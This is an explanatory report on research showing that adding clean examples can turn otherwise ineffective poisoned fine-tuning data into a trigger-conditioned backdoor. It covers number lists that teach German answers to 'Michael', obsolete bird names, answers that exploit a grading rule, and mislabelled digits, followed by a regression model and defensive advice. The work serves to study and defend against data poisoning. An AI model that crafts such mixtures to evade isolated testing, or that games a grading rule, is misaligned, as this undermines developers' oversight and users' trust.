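In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported a more extreme case, in which bad examples had almost no effect until the researchers added good ones. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only outputs made up entirely of numbers, so the 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model can still pick up a trait when trained on such data, an effect known as subliminal learning.

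A copy trained on these 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary chat questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

The extra training from a larger file does not explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture still gave no German answers, and training on 100,000 of Michael's lists without any clean ones gave German answers at most 4% of the time. When the file size was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero if all or none of the lists were clean. It peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were Michael's, although a second set of runs at that level reached only 37%.

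Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in three settings without subliminal learning. In the first, the bad examples answer Michael's requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book, which can make a model talk as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In the second, the bad examples exploit a stated grading rule, and a system prompt tells the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script. In the third, a small image classifier learns to call a digit "7" when a white patch appears in the corner.

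| Bad examples | Bad examples alone | With clean examples | With clean examples, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | 0% | 72.0% (100,000 added) | 0% |
| 600 old bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 added) | at most about 6% |
| 970 answers that exploit the grading rule | 6.7% | 15.7% (776 replaced) | 4.5% |
| 500 mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 added) | at most 0.3% |

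The grading result matters most for safety because it concerns misaligned answers to general questions. Replacing 776 of the 970 bad examples with good ones, which kept the file the same size, more than doubled misalignment under the grading prompt. The increase is modest compared with the untrained model's rate of 4.3%, and the researchers scored each run at its worst stage, which raises the figures slightly. The bird-name figures are probably too high. A reviewer reread 220 answers that the judge had counted as nineteenth-century and found a coherent persona in only 56% of them.

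Clean data strengthen only some kinds of bad data. In the same study, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice misaligned Qwen3-8B on their own. When the researchers added a trigger to the advice examples and mixed in 30,000 ordinary instructions without it, misalignment nearly disappeared on prompts without the trigger but stayed at about 40% on prompts with it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern. The effect of clean data seems to depend on whether the bad examples are strong enough to change the model's general behaviour by themselves.

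### A regression that reproduces the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the bad data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could predict the trait. The model associates the trait mostly with the task because the task is more prominent. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger instead.

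They express this as ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalising large weights. Let each training example be a row with a task feature and a trigger feature, and let the target be 1 if the row comes from the source with the trait and 0 otherwise. The regression chooses two weights to minimise

Σ (target − w_task × task − w_trigger × trigger)² + λ(w_task² + w_trigger²)

Suppose there are 100 bad rows, the task feature is 3, the trigger feature is 1, and the penalty λ is 10. To predict the target of 1 on the bad rows, 3w_task + w_trigger must be close to 1. A weight of 1 on the trigger alone achieves this with a penalty of 10. Weights of 0.3 on the task and 0.1 on the trigger fit just as well with a penalty of only 1, so the fitted weights are very close to these. A chat question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the predicted trait is only 0.10.

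We now add 100 clean rows with the same task feature, no trigger and a target of 0. With a task weight of 0.3, the model would predict 0.9 on each clean row, for a total squared error of 81. The regression therefore cuts the task weight to about 0.03 and raises the trigger's weight to 0.83. With 1,000 clean rows, the trigger's weight rises to 0.90.

When the trigger feature is 1, as in this example, the general formula for its weight is

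w_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/n_bad + c/(a + q·n_clean))

where c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature, here 10, and a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, here about 1.1. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one.

| Bad rows | Clean rows | Match q | Trigger's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | 0.10 |
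| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.33 |

In this example, using ten times as many bad rows barely strengthens the trigger if there are no matching clean rows for contrast. Adding 100 matching clean rows makes it eight times as strong. The last row shows that clean data cannot make up for too few bad examples.

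The formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Their files always included clean examples without the trigger, so the contrast was already there. With 100 bad rows, increasing the matching clean rows from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the trigger's weight only from 0.90 to 0.91.

Measurements of the models' internal activity fit the explanation reasonably well. An instruction to speak German moves this activity in a particular direction, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved it in the same direction. After training on Michael's lists alone, the activity moved a little in that direction for every name, by 100 units for Michael and 51 for the others. After training on the mixture, it moved by 600 units for Michael, while for other names hardly any of the change was in that direction.

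The regression leaves several results unexplained. It predicts that bad examples alone never teach the trait, but Gemma-3-4B learned to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 lists and no clean data, and after 200,000 it did so every time. The effect appeared with the AdamW training algorithm, the usual choice for language models, but Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

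### Which clean data strengthened the backdoor

Clean examples did the most harm when they closely matched the bad ones in everything except the trigger and the trait. With 10,000 of Michael's lists and 20,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 34% of the time. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered the rate to 28% if the original model had written the answers, and to 10% if the answers came from the public Alpaca dataset. When general instructions were the only clean data, the rate was zero.

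The types of contrast ranked in the same order in the bird experiment. The best contrast to an old bird name was the modern name of the same bird, with which Qwen3-8B used the nineteenth-century persona in 60% of its answers to Michael. The rate was about 40% with modern names of other birds and almost zero with general instructions.

In the grading experiment, even ordinary datasets had some effect. Misalignment under the grading prompt was 6.7% after training on the bad examples alone. When 80% of the data was clean, it was 15.7% if the clean data consisted of the model's own answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with Alpaca, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with school mathematics. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a developer can't assume that a general-purpose dataset is too different from the bad examples to affect misalignment.

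A very large amount of clean data can weaken the backdoor again when there are few bad examples. With 500 of Michael's lists and 100,000 clean ones, a training batch of 128 contains fewer than one of Michael's on average. The German rate was lower with this mix than with 25,000 clean lists, and with 200,000 it was close to zero. But with 1,500 of Michael's lists, the backdoor survived even 400,000 clean ones. Dilution is therefore an unreliable defence unless the developer already knows there are very few bad examples.

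### Why testing data separately can fail

A developer might check whether a suspect part of a file is dangerous by fine-tuning a model on that part alone and testing it. With Michael's lists, the model would give no German answers, so the developer would approve the lists. A filter applied to one example at a time would detect only numbers. The clean lists are harmless and would also pass both checks, but training on both sets of lists together produces the backdoor.

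A more reliable test is to train one model on the whole mixture and another on the mixture without the suspect part, then compare them. This requires two full training runs, and the comparison still depends on the prompts. The developer should add names, system prompts and formats from the suspect part to ordinary test questions. They don't have to match exactly. A mention of the sea was enough in the fish experiment, and in the grading experiment, a system prompt that only resembled the trigger produced 9.5% misaligned answers, compared with 15.7% for the trigger itself.

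Removing the feature that distinguishes the bad examples may work better than searching for it. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. They suggest removing or standardising features such as templates and source tags before combining data from different sources, though they have not tested this as a defence.

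If a developer cannot remove the feature, adding it to the trusted examples may help. In the regression, when the 1,000 clean rows also contain the trigger, its weight falls from 0.10 to about 0.01 instead of rising to 0.90. A provider that receives a file with an unusual system prompt could therefore put the same prompt on its trusted examples. This is a prediction from a simplified model, and the method works only for features that the provider can see.

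This also qualifies the advice to make trusted examples resemble the customer's file. Eiras and colleagues got excellent protection by matching the file's format, but they applied the same rewriting to the trusted examples, so no remaining feature distinguished the bad data. Trusted examples that match the task but lack a backdoor's trigger provide the contrast that strengthens the backdoor.

The feature that distinguishes trusted from untrusted data can also be accidental. In the financial-advice experiment of Rao and colleagues, the distinguishing feature was that the good answers were longer. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A developer should therefore compare the length, layout and source of trusted and untrusted examples before training, as well as their content.

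It is uncertain how often good data create a backdoor outside experiments. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and built the datasets themselves, usually with the name Michael as the trigger. They have not tested full fine-tuning of larger models. But a developer who combines data from several sources could create the same conditions by accident, for example if one source has both a hidden fault and its own system prompt.
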